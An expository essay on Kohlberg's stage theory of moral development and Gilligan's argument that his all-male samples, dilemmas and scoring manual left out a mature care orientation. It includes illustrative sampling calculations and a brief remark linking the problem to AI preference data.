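# Sample composition and missing moral orientations: from stage models of moral development to AI preference data

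## Kohlberg's stages and Gilligan's objection

Lawrence Kohlberg (1927–1987) was an American psychologist who studied how moral reasoning changes between childhood and adulthood. He proposed a stage model, in which moral reasoning develops through a fixed order of stages, each more adequate than the last. He formed its categories from interviews with boys and then applied them to everyone. Carol Gilligan, a psychologist who worked with him at Harvard, argued from 1977 onwards that he had therefore missed a way of moral thinking centred on care and scored it as immature. More generally, people who build a theory of judgment from one group's answers may have no category for how others think. Developers of AI systems face a version of this problem today, because they train those systems on people's judgments about which responses are better.

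Kohlberg started from the work of Jean Piaget, a Swiss developmental psychologist who had found that children's moral judgment shifts at about the age of 10 or 11. Younger children tend to think that a boy who broke 15 cups while trying to help his mother did worse than a boy who broke one cup while stealing cookies, whereas older children consider what each boy meant to do. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) recounts that Kohlberg suspected moral thinking keeps developing through adolescence and devised an interview to find out.

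### The Heinz dilemma and the six stages

The interview consists of short stories, each involving a hard choice. In the best-known story, a woman is dying of cancer. A local druggist has discovered a drug that might save her, and he charges $2,000 for a small dose, ten times what it costs him to make. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only about $1,000. He asks the druggist to lower the price or let him pay later. The druggist refuses, and Heinz breaks into the store and steals the drug. The interviewer asks whether he should have done that.

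Kohlberg scored people's reasons, not their verdicts. One child might approve of the theft because Heinz asked first, took nothing big and will escape punishment, while another might condemn it because thieves go to jail. Both children reason in the same way, by working out what the authorities will allow. To draw out this reasoning, the interviewer also asked whether Heinz had a right to steal, whether he violated the druggist's rights, and what sentence a judge should give him.

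Kohlberg sorted the answers into six stages and grouped the stages into three levels: preconventional (stages 1 and 2), conventional (3 and 4) and postconventional (5 and 6). The answers below follow Crain's examples, but for stage 6 Crain gives Kohlberg's own argument instead of a respondent's answer.

| Stage | What makes an act right | A typical answer about Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obedience and punishment | Authorities permit it and do not punish it | He was wrong, because stealing is against the law and he will go to jail. |
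| 2. Individualism and exchange | It serves one's own interests, often through a fair trade of favours | He might steal it if he wants his wife to live, but he need not if he would rather marry someone younger. |
| 3. Good interpersonal relationships | It comes from good motives and concern for people close to one | He was right, because he is a good man trying to save someone he loves. |
| 4. Maintaining the social order | It respects the laws and duties that hold society together | He meant well, but if everyone broke the law for a good reason there would be chaos. |
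| 5. Social contract and individual rights | It protects basic rights, under laws that people can change democratically | Life matters more than property, so he should save even a stranger, and the judge should punish him lightly. |
| 6. Universal principles | It gives every party equal respect | Even the druggist would put life before property if he did not know whether he would turn out to be the druggist or the dying wife. |

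The dispute with Gilligan concerns stages 3 and 4. Don, a 13-year-old whom Kohlberg scored at stage 3, blamed the druggist for overcharging and letting someone die. He said that Heinz loved his wife, that anyone would have done the same, and that a judge would see that. His whole answer is about what the people in the story are like and how they treat one another. A stage 4 respondent joked that he did not want to sound like Spiro Agnew, the American vice-president known for his law-and-order speeches, and then argued that society falls apart if each person follows his own beliefs about right and wrong. Both he and the stage 1 child appeal to the law, but only he can explain what laws are for.

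Kohlberg put the second of these answers higher because concern for others' feelings works well between two people who know each other, but strangers in a large society cannot rely on it and need rules that bind everyone. Somebody at stage 4 still understands that Heinz had good motives but gives more weight to the need for such rules. In Kohlberg's ordering, then, people mature by subordinating their concern for particular others to a concern for law, and later to a concern for rights. Gilligan went on to ask whether the concern for particular others could itself mature into something more than Don's answer.

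Three further claims turned Kohlberg's classification of interview answers into a theory of everyone's moral development. He claimed that people move through the stages in a fixed order without skipping any, though they may stop before the top. He also claimed that each stage is more adequate than the one before, because it keeps the earlier stage's insight and can handle problems that the earlier stage could not. The psychologist James Rest offered some support for this when he presented adolescents with arguments from different stages. They understood the lower-stage arguments but disliked them, and they preferred the highest-stage argument they heard, whether or not they fully understood it.

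Finally, Kohlberg claimed that the sequence is universal. He granted that cultures teach different beliefs but held that the reasoning behind them develops in the same way everywhere. Children in one place may learn that fighting over an insult is wrong, and children in another that it is honourable. Both groups would talk about whether they will get into trouble at stage 1, and about what would happen to society at stage 4.

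A fixed order of stages would, by itself, only describe how some people change. If each stage is also considered more adequate than the one before, a lower score means worse reasoning. If the stages are considered universal as well, that judgment applies even to people who had no part in forming the categories.

Stage 6, the top of the scale, was always its weakest part. By the early 1980s Kohlberg had stopped scoring anyone at that stage and called it a "theoretical stage", because he and other researchers were not finding people who consistently reasoned at that level. Stage 6 drew on the philosophers Immanuel Kant and John Rawls, so the end point that gave the sequence its direction was more a philosophical ideal than an observed way of thinking. According to Crain, Kohlberg had also concluded that his dilemmas failed to draw out the difference between stages 5 and 6. This second reason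 for the change is perhaps more telling, because it means he accepted that a form of moral reasoning might exist without his interview eliciting it.

### What Gilligan objected to

Gilligan set out her objection in a 1977 essay and a 1982 book. The essay, reprinted as Gilligan (1985), *In a Different Voice*, begins from a 1969 report by Kohlberg and a colleague that stage 3 was the characteristic mode of women's moral judgment. Gilligan found it paradoxical that the traits for which women have traditionally been called good, their care for others and sensitivity to others' needs, mark them as deficient on the scale. She suggested that the fault might lie in the standard rather than in the women's thinking. Kohlberg had derived his categories from research on males, and as long as that was so, she wrote, "divergence from the masculine standard can be seen only as a failure of development."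 She described women's reasoning as also moving through Kohlberg's three broad levels, which she did not dispute. She objected to the step from stage 3 to stage 4, where the good comes to be defined in terms of society instead of relationships. Mary Jeanne Larrabee, who edited *An Ethic of Care* (1993), a collection of papers on the debate, reads Gilligan as meaning to supplement Kohlberg's theory, not discard it.

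An example in the essay comes from George Eliot's novel *The Mill on the Floss*. Maggie Tulliver's brother has condemned her for a secret friendship. She admits she has been wrong, but tells him that if he ever did something very wrong, she would be sorry for the pain it brought him and would not want him punished. Gilligan expected Kohlberg to call this an eloquent defence of a stage 3 position. Gilligan herself saw a confrontation between two ways of judging, and thought nobody had yet explained how they fit together.

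Gilligan's evidence came mainly from women facing a real decision. In *Disrupting the Story* (2026), she recalls wanting to know how people think about morality when they will have to live with the outcome. In 1973, after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Roe v. Wade*, she and Mary Belenky, then a graduate student, began interviewing pregnant women who were considering abortion. The essay covers 29 of them. Gilligan asked each woman about her decision and then gave her three of Kohlberg's standard dilemmas. She heard the women speak repeatedly of selfishness and responsibility, and treat the moral problem as how to exercise care and avoid causing hurt.

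### Orientation and stage

Gilligan's later work made explicit a distinction that the early essay only partly drew, between a moral orientation, which is a way of framing what a moral problem is about, and how advanced the reasoning within that frame is. According to the philosopher Carse (1991), orientations differ in the reasoning strategies people use and the moral themes they emphasise when they interpret a problem. In *Moral orientation and moral development* (1987), Gilligan compares a change of orientation to switching between seeing a vase and seeing two faces in an ambiguous drawing. The lines stay the same, but the viewer groups them differently, and usually finds one grouping more compelling even after seeing both.

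Imagine two teenagers, a boy and a girl, who each disagree with their parents about religion. The boy says that he has a right to his own religious opinions and that he respects his parents' views. He sees a problem of competing claims, in which he must hold to his convictions without denying his parents theirs. The girl says that she understands why her new ideas frighten her parents, but that they ought to listen and try to understand what she believes. She is looking for a way to stay close to them despite their differences, without giving in.

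The boy's account shows the justice orientation, which treats moral problems as conflicts between claims, to be settled by rights, equality and fair rules. The girl's account shows the care orientation, which treats them as questions of how to respond to need and sustain relationships without abandoning anyone, oneself included. MoralEdK12, a website on moral education, summarizes the two orientations as injunctions: do not treat others unfairly, and do not turn away from someone in need.

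Neither teenager's framing determines how mature the reasoning is. A claim of right can be a child's insistence or a worked-out principle, and Gilligan thought care also has less and more developed forms. She described three levels of it in the abortion interviews. An 18-year-old at the lowest level said there was no right decision to make, since she did not want to be pregnant. Women at the middle level thought being good meant looking after others, often at their own expense. At the highest level, a woman judged by the principle of not hurting anyone, including herself. Gilligan therefore treated self-sacrifice as something women grow out of, rather than as the ideal of the care orientation.

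Bill Puka challenges this part of her account in a chapter of Larrabee's collection. He proposes that the three levels are mostly strategies women use to cope with domination and rejection, rather than steps in a general moral development. He points out that Gilligan's studies did not observe any one woman passing through all three. This is a serious gap in the case for a developmental sequence, but it does less damage to the idea of a care orientation, since people may frame problems in terms of care whether or not their ways of doing so develop in sequence.

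### Three claims that need different evidence

Gilligan's readers, and at times Gilligan herself, have conflated three claims: that women score lower than men on Kohlberg's scale, that women reason differently from men, and that Kohlberg's theory omits a moral orientation. Any one of these could be true while the others are false.

To find out whether women score lower on average, researchers have to give the same dilemmas to men and women of similar age, schooling and occupation and compare their stages. In 1985 Crain noted Rest's view that Gilligan had exaggerated the difference. Even a real difference would not by itself show that the scale is biased, because it could also mean that women have had fewer occasions to develop. Kohlberg explained it this way, and he expected women to move past stage 3 once they faced problems that reach beyond personal relationships.

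Stage scores cannot show whether women reason differently, because the scale does not record orientation. Testing for a difference requires a separate coding scheme for orientation, applied to men and women discussing the same problems. A woman talking about her pregnancy may well say more about relationships than a man talking about a stolen drug, but the topic alone could explain the difference. Gilligan's position on sex varied. The Harvard Crimson's *Exploring Voices in a World of Difference* (1991) quotes her telling critics that she deliberately titled the book "in a different voice" and not "in a woman's voice", and quotes the book as characterising that voice "not by gender but by theme". In the same article she says that "sex difference is the tendency". The writer Susan Faludi complained there that Gilligan disavowed generalisations about the sexes and then seemed to make them.

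The claim that Kohlberg's stages omit mature care reasoning does not depend on a sex difference. Even if men and women used care reasoning equally often and had the same average scores, the stages could still lack a place for its mature form, and would then underrate everyone who used it. To establish the omission, a researcher has to show that care reasoning is coherent and distinguishable from justice reasoning, that some people do it better than others, and that Kohlberg's interview fails to elicit the better forms or his scoring fails to credit them.

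A small study can contribute to that argument because a few clear cases can show that a way of reasoning exists, though not how common it is. Interviews with women alone cannot show that men lack it. Gilligan later acknowledged the limits of her own study, writing in *Revisiting "In a Different Voice"*, "The women weren't a sample; the study was exploratory, not statistical."

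## Who was interviewed, and what an absent group removes from a theory

A theory-building sample is the group of people whose answers a researcher uses to form a theory's categories. They influence the theory more than later participants do, because later participants usually answer existing questions and are scored on an existing scale. Kohlberg's theory-building sample was all male. Piaget, whose research Kohlberg took as his model, had also started with boys.

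### Piaget and the game of marbles

Piaget opened *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932) with a study of boys playing marbles. The game suited him because older boys teach the rules to younger ones and the players settle their quarrels without an adult. Piaget asked boys of different ages to show him how to play, and then asked whether they could invent a new rule and whether it would be fair to use it. According to Crain, Piaget found that younger children regard rules as fixed and absolute, while older children think that players may change a rule if everyone agrees.

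Piaget drew a general account of morality from findings like these. According to the Centre Jean Piaget's short description of his book, *Le jugement moral chez l'enfant*, he held that children construct norms by cooperating with others, and that cooperation frees them from egocentrism. He distinguished unilateral respect, which involves coercion, from the mutual respect that develops between peers. On this view, children who can agree on rules with their equals have made considerable moral progress, and a boy arguing about marbles is preparing for adult life under law.

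Piaget also looked at girls' games, including hide-and-seek. He found none with rules as elaborate as those of marbles, and he noticed that girls were more willing to make exceptions and accept changes. He took this to mean that girls had a weaker legal sense than boys, and kept the account he had drawn from the boys. But a girl who bends a rule so that a younger child can stay in the game may be attending to something Piaget was not measuring. Hide-and-seek may also need fewer rules than marbles. Piaget did not need to choose between these explanations, because he was asking how far girls had developed the legal sense he had already found in boys.

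Piaget's case suggests that a more inclusive sample is not enough to prevent an omission. He watched girls and recorded how they differed from boys, but he formed no category from what he saw.

### Kohlberg's 72 boys

Kohlberg extended Piaget's project into adolescence in his University of Chicago doctoral dissertation, *The Development of Modes of Moral Thinking and Choice in the Years 10 to 16* (1958). The title gives the participants' ages but not their sex. Crain describes the core sample as 72 boys from middle- and lower-class families in Chicago, aged 10, 13 and 16. *Carol Gilligan*, an online profile from Feminist Voices, adds that the participants in Kohlberg's early studies were all white.

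Interviewing boys of three ages once each can show that older boys answer differently from younger ones, but not that any particular boy moves from one way of answering to the next. Kohlberg and his colleagues therefore had to go back to the same people over many years. *A longitudinal study of moral judgment* (1983) presents the results for 58 boys over 20 years. They were also 10, 13 and 16 at the start, and were between about 30 and 36 by the end. Following the same people for so long is a demanding way to test whether stages come in a fixed order, but it doesn't widen the range of people whose answers the stages were based on.

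Kohlberg set out the first version of his stage theory in his dissertation before he added girls to the research. Crain reports that his later samples included younger children, delinquents, and boys and girls from other American cities and other countries.

Kohlberg may have started with boys partly for practical reasons. His 72 participants covered three ages and two social classes, which made six groups averaging 12 boys each. If he had also divided participants by sex, he would have had groups of about six, or needed 144 people to keep groups of 12. Piaget's example may also have made boys seem the natural place to begin. These are guesses about motive, and Gilligan's argument does not depend on them, because the interviews left out girls whatever the reason.

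### Gilligan's sampling argument

In her 1987 essay, Gilligan explains how a group's absence from the first study can go on shaping a theory after researchers have begun to include that group. Her reasoning can be set out in steps:

1. A researcher forms categories by sorting the first set of answers.
2. If a way of reasoning is rare among the people who gave those answers, the researcher has little occasion to form a category for it.
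3. Later researchers score new participants using the categories that already exist.
4. When a new participant reasons in the missing way, a scorer has to assign the answer to whichever existing category it most resembles, or leave it unscored.
5. Later samples therefore produce more scores on the old scale, and no new category, however many women they include.

Suppose a transport researcher interviews only drivers and sorts their journeys into "own car", "shared car" and "taxi". She then sends a questionnaire with those three boxes to a whole city. Cyclists who reply must tick something, perhaps "own car" because they own the bicycle. She could get thousands of replies, and send out more questionnaires, without learning that anybody cycles.

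By this argument, Kohlberg could not answer Gilligan just by pointing to the girls he interviewed later. Scorers could place the girls on his scale even if it had no suitable place for some of what the girls said.

A later sample could still add a category, and the conclusion is too strong if it rules this out. Scorers may notice that some answers fit badly, and a theorist may revise the scheme. Kohlberg revised his, most visibly when he stopped scoring anyone at stage 6. In a chapter of Larrabee's collection, John Broughton points out that Kohlberg also responded to his critics by adding some notions of care and responsibility to his assessment of moral development.

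Researchers can remove an unused category more easily than they can notice a missing one. An unused stage appears in the results as a column of zeros, which gives a researcher reason to ask what went wrong, but a missing orientation is hidden because scorers have assigned the relevant answers to other columns. To find it, someone has to suspect that something is missing and go back to the interviews or conduct new ones. The argument also applies to Gilligan's own categories, since the women she interviewed were mainly white and middle class.

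Leaving out a group removes a way of reasoning from a theory only if that way of reasoning is concentrated in the group. If boys and girls had been equally likely to reason mainly in terms of care, Kohlberg could have found care reasoning among his boys, and interviewing girls would only have given him more examples of it. His stages might still have omitted mature care reasoning, but his all-male sample could not have been the cause.

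### Who focused on care

Gilligan's evidence for such a difference comes from a study that she reported in the 1987 essay and published with Jane Attanucci in 1988 as *Two Moral Orientations*. Eighty educated North Americans each described a moral conflict they had faced, and the researchers classified the considerations each person raised as justice or care. They counted a person as having a focus if at least 75 per cent of the considerations fell in one orientation. Someone who raised six considerations about rights and fairness and two about another person's needs would therefore have a justice focus, despite having also talked about care.

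Of the 80 people, 55 raised considerations of both justice and care, so most could see a moral problem in both ways. But 54 had a focus, meaning that they gave one kind of consideration much more room than the other. These 54 were the 25 people who raised only one kind and 29 who raised both but leaned heavily towards one. The remaining 26 divided their considerations more evenly.

Of the men who had a focus, all but one focused on justice. About a third of the women focused on care. If Gilligan and Attanucci had interviewed only men, they would have found one person with a care focus, and might well have treated him as an oddity.

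Kohlberg attributed women's stage 3 reasoning to a lack of opportunities to develop. That explanation is harder to apply to the women in this sample because they were educated, although education is only one kind of opportunity. But a sample of educated North Americans cannot show how common a care focus is in the general population.

Gilligan has since described the study differently. In *The Wonder of Interpersonal Relationships VIc*, William Bergquist quotes her recollection, from her 2023 book, that the participants were medical students responding to Kohlberg's hypothetical dilemmas. In this version, half the men considered only justice, half considered both justice and care, and none considered only care. A third of the women considered only justice, a third considered both, and a third considered only care.

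In both accounts, about a third of the women favoured care, but the accounts differ on what the researchers asked, which matters for the sampling argument. If women had shown a care focus when answering Kohlberg's own dilemmas, we could reasonably infer that he would have found it too if he had interviewed girls in the 1950s. The 1987 and 1988 texts are the better authority because they are closer to the research. According to them, the researchers asked about real conflicts, so the findings leave open how girls would have answered Kohlberg's questions.

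### How much difference 58 boys could make

The following calculation illustrates how much an all-male sample might hide, but it is not an estimate of what happened in Chicago. Suppose that 2 per cent of males and 33 per cent of females have a care focus, roughly as Gilligan and Attanucci found. If a researcher independently picks *n* people from a population in which a fraction *p* has a care focus, the chance of picking nobody with that focus is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

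The chance of finding nobody with the orientation among 58 males, the number in the twenty-year study, is 0.98^58, or about 0.31. In a population that is half female, the average rate is 17.5 per cent, and the chance of finding nobody with it among 58 people is 0.825^58, or about 0.000014.

| | 58 males | 58 people from a half-female population |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number with a care focus | about 1 | about 10 |
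| Chance of finding none | 31 per cent | about 1 in 70,000 |
| Chance of finding three or more | 11 per cent | more than 99 per cent |

If the researcher selects exactly 29 males and 29 females, the chance of finding none is even smaller, about 1 in 200,000.

The bottom row is probably more relevant to Gilligan's argument than the chance of finding nobody at all. A researcher is unlikely to form a category from one unusual interview, which could come from a misunderstanding or an eccentric boy. Three or more similar interviews begin to look like a pattern, though the number three is arbitrary. On these assumptions, a researcher with 58 males would usually find fewer than three such interviews, while one with a mixed sample would almost certainly find at least three.

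The result is sensitive to the estimated rate among males, which rests on one man. If the true rate were 5 per cent, 58 males would include about three with a care focus, and the chance of finding none would fall from 31 to 5 per cent. If it were 10 per cent, they would include about six, and the chance of finding none would be roughly 1 in 450. In that case Kohlberg would very probably have interviewed several boys with a care focus, and the makeup of his sample could not explain his failure to form a category for it.

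The rate among educated participants in the 1980s may not have applied to Kohlberg's boys. Some of them were only 10, and boys may talk more about care before they learn how men are supposed to talk. Gilligan's later work strengthens this doubt, since in the 2023 book that Bergquist quotes, she asks why people fail to recognise boys' tenderness and emotional intelligence. Kohlberg's boys also grew up in a different period, and some came from poorer families.

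The calculation also depends on people showing the same focus whatever the problem. Gilligan and Attanucci's participants chose which conflict to describe, but Kohlberg's boys responded to prepared stories such as the one about Heinz. If only 10 per cent of girls had shown a care focus in response to those stories, and boys had stayed at 2 per cent, a mixed sample of 58 would have contained three or four people with a care focus instead of ten. The chance of finding none would be about 3 per cent. Including girls would still have made a care focus easier to find, but a researcher could have overlooked it more easily than if ten people had shown it.

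### Care in the boys' own answers

Even if the illustrative rates are right, they cover only people who focus on care, and a researcher can also hear about care from people who don't. In Gilligan and Attanucci's study, some men raised both justice and care considerations. A boy who spends three quarters of an interview on rights and the rest on what Heinz's wife needs has a justice focus, but the interviewer could still begin to form a category for care from his answers.

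Some of the boys Kohlberg interviewed did express care. Don, the 13-year-old who blamed the druggist for letting someone die, talked about Heinz's love for his wife. Kohlberg placed this concern at stage 3 of his theory. The all-male sample may explain why he seldom or never met someone who reasoned about a whole problem in terms of care, and so had few well-developed examples of that reasoning. But it does not explain why he treated the care he did hear as a step toward a concern with law and rights.

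Gilligan also offered an explanation that does not depend on the sample. In Larrabee's summary of her view, Kohlberg's theory emphasized justice and so confined his investigations to it. If that is correct, interviewing girls might have changed little. Kohlberg could have interpreted their answers as a weaker grasp of justice, as Piaget did with girls' games. A defender of the sampling argument can reply that ten people who reason in an unfamiliar way are harder to dismiss than one, and that Gilligan did notice the care orientation once she listened to women.

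But when Gilligan interviewed women, she also changed the questions. The women in her abortion study talked about their own decisions before they discussed any of Kohlberg's dilemmas. Her findings therefore do not separate the effect of interviewing women from the effect of asking different questions.

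## How the dilemmas and the scoring manual sorted care answers

Gilligan nearly ran a study that would have separated the effect of Kohlberg's questions from the effect of his all-male sample. Larrabee recounts in *Gender and Moral Development* that in the early 1970s Gilligan was preparing to interview Harvard students facing the Vietnam draft, but Richard Nixon ended the draft before she could. The draft applied only to men, so she would have heard men discussing a real decision of their own. If they had talked mostly about care, that would have suggested that Kohlberg heard so little about it because of his questions rather than his sample. She instead studied women who were deciding whether to have an abortion.

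A ready-made dilemma defines most of the problem in advance. The Heinz story specifies who is involved, what each person stands to lose and what Heinz can do. The interviewer then asks whether he should steal the drug, which leaves the respondent to rank a life against a druggist's property. A respondent who wants to know what Heinz's wife wants, or whether a neighbour might lend him the money, cannot find out.

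People who describe a conflict of their own decide what the moral problem is, and that choice is evidence of their orientation. But the researcher loses some control, because if one person describes cheating in an exam and another describes leaving home, a difference in their reasoning may come from the problems they chose.

### The abortion-decision study

Counselling services referred the 29 women in Gilligan's study. Some were undecided about having an abortion and wanted to think it through, some came because a counsellor was worried about repeated abortions, and others were willing to help with research. Gilligan describes them as diverse in age, race and social class, unlike the educated participants in her later study with Attanucci. Twenty-one chose abortion, four decided to have the baby, one miscarried and three remained in doubt.

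Gilligan asked each woman what alternatives she was considering, the reasons for and against each, who else was involved, and how the decision affected her view of herself and her relationships. She then looked at how the women used the words "selfish" and "responsible". From changes in what those words meant, she derived three levels of care reasoning and two transitions between them.

At the first level, a woman considers what she needs to get by. One 18-year-old was weighing two wishes of her own. She thought a baby would give her a chance to marry and leave home, but would also stop her doing other things she wanted. A 17-year-old had begun to move beyond this. She had wanted a baby because she was lonely, but now called that selfish, since she had not thought about what a child would need from her. She still wanted the baby but thought she should have an abortion. In Gilligan's account,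 this gap between "want" and "should" marks the first transition.

At the second level, being good means looking after others, and a woman's own needs do not count. One 25-year-old had an abortion she did not want, because her lover was married and she felt responsible for what might happen to his wife. She later blamed him, and her resentment damaged the relationship she had been trying to protect. Gilligan sees this as a contradiction, because a morality of not hurting people cannot consistently ignore the hurt to the woman herself.

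The word "selfish" appears again in the second transition, now as a question. A 24-year-old Catholic woman was pregnant again two months after giving birth. She believed abortion takes a life, but her doctor had advised against another pregnancy and her family was short of money. She also did not want to be tied down by two children, and wondered whether that reason was selfish. She concluded some of her reasons were selfish, but still called the decision good and honest, and said she had hidden none of her feelings about it.

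A woman at the third level includes herself among the people she must not hurt. Another 25-year-old, deciding whether to have a second abortion, said she had a responsibility to herself, and planned to leave her lover while hurting him as little as possible. When Gilligan gave her the Heinz dilemma, she asked who would be hurt more, the druggist who loses some money or the person who loses her life.

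As Puka pointed out, Gilligan did not observe any woman passing through all three levels. Her best evidence for a sequence therefore comes from women who criticised their own earlier reasoning, as the 17-year-old did. The ages in the essay's examples also fit a sequence, since the women at the first level are teenagers and the two at the third are 25 and 29. But people tend to describe their latest view as the wiser one, and Gilligan chose the examples to illustrate levels she had formed from the same interviews.

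### What happens when the dilemma changes

To find out how much the dilemma affects people's answers, researchers have to give the same people several kinds of dilemma. Rothbart, Hanley and Albert did this in *Gender Differences in Moral Reasoning* (1986) with 25 men and 25 women, all students at the University of Oregon aged 18 to 25. Each student discussed the Heinz dilemma, then how people should make decisions about physical intimacy, and then a moral dilemma from their own life. The researchers expected the Heinz dilemma to draw out justice reasoning and the intimacy question to draw out care reasoning.

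The coders classified the answers with a scheme that Nona Lyons, who worked with Gilligan, had published in 1983. They went through each interview statement by statement. Statements about other people's welfare, keeping a relationship going, the particular situation or care for oneself counted as care. Statements about rules, obligations, fairness, principles or the duties of a role counted as justice. The coders did not know each speaker's sex. Two of them independently coded five of the interviews and agreed 83 per cent of the time.

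The table gives the average share of statements that concerned justice.

| | Heinz | Physical intimacy | Own dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 65% | 35% | 41% |
| Men | 70% | 38% | 54% |

The justice share was lower on the intimacy dilemma than on the Heinz dilemma, by 30 percentage points among women and 32 among men. The gap between the sexes was 5 points on Heinz, 3 on intimacy and 13 on people's own dilemmas. The effect of the dilemma was very large, while the effect of sex was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

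Rothbart and colleagues also counted which orientation led in each person's answers. On the Heinz dilemma, 76 per cent of the students relied mainly on justice, and on the intimacy dilemma 78 per cent relied mainly on care. On the students' own dilemmas, 56 per cent relied mainly on care and 40 per cent on justice. Over the whole interview, 14 of the 23 men with a leading orientation favoured justice, compared with 5 of the 23 women, a significant difference. This is compatible with a modest difference in averages, because counting each person's leading orientation can magnify it. If men average 54 per cent justice and women 41 per cent, the averages are only 13 points apart but fall on opposite sides of 50 per cent.

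On the Heinz dilemma, 16 of the 22 women with a leading orientation favoured justice. Six favoured care, as did 2 of 24 men. If girls in 1950s Chicago had answered in the same way, Kohlberg would have heard mostly justice reasoning from them too, with a few more care-led interviews than the boys gave him. College students in the 1980s are an uncertain guide to those girls, and the threshold for a leading orientation, more than half, is looser than the 75 per cent Gilligan used for a focus. Still, the result suggests that Kohlberg missed more care reasoning through his choice of dilemma than through his choice of participants.

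Younger people respond somewhat differently. Another team gave abstract and interpersonal dilemmas to 69 middle-class children and adolescents in the American Midwest and scored their answers with Lyons's scheme. Girls emphasised care more than justice, while boys emphasised the two equally. On the interpersonal dilemmas, younger participants leaned towards care and older ones towards justice.

Kohlberg would have predicted that age pattern, and it is hard to reconcile with Gilligan's theory. But Lyons's scheme records how much a person talks about care, not how well, so it cannot rule out that some adults reach a mature form of care. The researchers also changed the sex of the main character in the Heinz story, which made no difference to people's reasoning.

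The type of dilemma affects stage scores as well as orientation. In *The Effects of Sex, Sex-role, and Dilemma*, Wark gave 110 undergraduates a short form of Kohlberg's test and asked each for two real-life dilemmas, one personal and one impersonal. The students reasoned at a lower stage about the real-life dilemmas than about the hypothetical ones, and at the lowest stage about the personal dilemmas. Wark found no sex difference in moral maturity. In *Real-Life Moral Judgment*, 40 men and 40 women judged Kohlberg's dilemmas and four from their own experience. Their judgments also varied with the dilemma, and the sexes did not differ overall.

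Kohlberg's defenders can argue that people reason less well when they are personally involved. Personal problems may instead lead people to raise considerations that Kohlberg's scorers can credit only at the lower stages. Wark's scores are compatible with both explanations.

### Asking for another solution

People may also be able to give answers other than their first. D. Kay Johnston, a doctoral student at Harvard, tested this in the 1980s with 60 children aged 11 and 15. She used fables, including one about a porcupine that asks a family of moles to share their cave for the winter. The moles agree, but the cave is small and the quills scratch them. When the moles ask the porcupine to leave, it refuses.

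Johnston asked the children what the problem was and how they would solve it. Some said the cave belonged to the moles, so the porcupine had to go. Others looked for an arrangement that suited everyone, such as wrapping the porcupine in a blanket or digging a bigger cave. When she then asked whether there was another way to solve the problem, about half of the children switched orientation, according to Gilligan's 1987 essay. Others switched after the interviewer gave them a hint, for instance that some people would make a rule and others would try to satisfy all the animals. Johnston also asked which solution was best.

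A child who begins with the moles' property rights and then suggests a blanket could give both answers from the start. Her first answer shows which frame came to mind, or which she thought the adult wanted, but not the limit of her ability. Orientation therefore differs from stage as Kohlberg understood it, because he held that people at stage 3 cannot produce stage 4 reasoning just because an interviewer asks for something different.

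Children who needed the hint provide weaker evidence, since the interviewer had partly described the other frame to them. They may have understood a care solution without being able to think of one unaided. Suggesting a blanket for the porcupine also doesn't show that a child can reason about care in a mature way. But Johnston's method suggests that Kohlberg might have found more care answers among his 72 boys, even without interviewing girls, if he had asked the boys for another way to see the problem.

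### From an answer to a stage

Kohlberg's interviewers did ask many follow-up questions, but they asked them to clarify the reasons for a choice the story had already defined. The scoring then worked from those reasons. Anne Colby, Kohlberg and their colleagues developed a scoring manual, a rulebook by which trained coders assign interview answers to stages. Its method is called Standard Issue Scoring, and for the Heinz dilemma it works roughly as follows:

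1. The scorer decides which of two "issues" an argument supports. An argument for stealing the drug supports life, and one against stealing supports law.
2. The scorer identifies the value the person appeals to, such as property or affection, and why the person thinks it matters.
3. The scorer looks through the manual's "criterion judgments", which are model reasons grouped by issue and stage, for one that matches in substance as well as in wording.
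4. The scorer combines the stages of all the matched reasons into an overall score.

The content of the criterion judgments tends to place a concern for relationships at stage 3. Gilligan quotes Kohlberg's description of the good at stage 3 as "what pleases or helps others and is approved of by them," which combines a wish to help people with a wish for their approval. The two often go together, as in women at Gilligan's second level, but the woman who planned to leave her lover considerately expected other people to call her aggressive. She still had the concern for others but had given up much of the need for approval.

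To score her above stage 3, a scorer has to match her reasons to the model reasons for a higher stage, which are mostly about the social order, a social contract or basic rights. Her question about who would be hurt more might earn a higher stage if the scorer read it as a claim that life has priority over property. But she apparently meant to compare two people's injuries, and the closest match for that would probably be the sympathy of stage 3. She can therefore get a higher score for the same reasoning if she puts it in terms of rights.

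The team wrote the manual's criterion judgments from the interviews of seven boys in the twenty-year study, then used them to score the remaining participants. This was a sensible way to avoid testing the stages on the same answers that had produced them, but it meant that the manual was based on a very small group. Using the earlier illustrative rates of care focus, 2 per cent for males and 33 per cent for females, the chance that seven randomly chosen males include anyone with a care focus is about 13 per cent. For seven people chosen at random from a half-female population, it is about 74 per cent.

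### Amy and Jake

The best-known example of the scoring problem comes from Gilligan's 1982 book, which has the same title as her essay. Amy and Jake, two bright 11-year-olds in the same school class, both answered the Heinz dilemma. Neither fitted gender stereotypes, since Amy wanted to be a scientist and Jake preferred English to maths.

Jake was sure that Heinz should steal the drug. He said a life is worth more than money, and the druggist could earn another thousand dollars but Heinz could not get his wife back. He compared the dilemma to a maths problem with humans. He thought that if Heinz were caught, the judge should be lenient, because laws can contain mistakes.

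Amy seemed less certain. She thought Heinz should not steal the drug, but that his wife should not die either. She thought he might be able to borrow the money. If he stole the drug, he might go to jail, and then his wife might fall ill again with nobody to get her more. She thought Heinz and the druggist should talk it out.

Gilligan reports that Jake's answers would score as a mixture of stages 3 and 4 and Amy's as a mixture of stages 2 and 3, a full stage lower. The table breaks Amy's answer into five points and illustrates how a scorer might treat each, but these are not official scores.

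| Amy's point | Under Kohlberg's manual | Under Lyons's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Heinz could borrow the money | Avoids the choice between life and law, so hard to match | Care: the particular situation |
| He should not steal | Supports law but gives no reason | Justice: a rule |
| His wife should not die | Concern for someone close, stage 3 | Care: another's welfare |
| If he is in jail, she may fall ill with no one to help | Fear of the practical consequences of punishment, stage 2 | Care: another's welfare |
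| They should talk it out | Hard to match, or goodwill at stage 3 | Care: the relationship |

The fourth point is the clearest example of how an answer can lose its meaning in scoring. Amy mentioned jail because of what it would do to Heinz's wife, while a child at stage 2 might mention it because it would be unpleasant for Heinz. A careful scorer could notice the difference but would still have to place Amy's concern somewhere on the scale.

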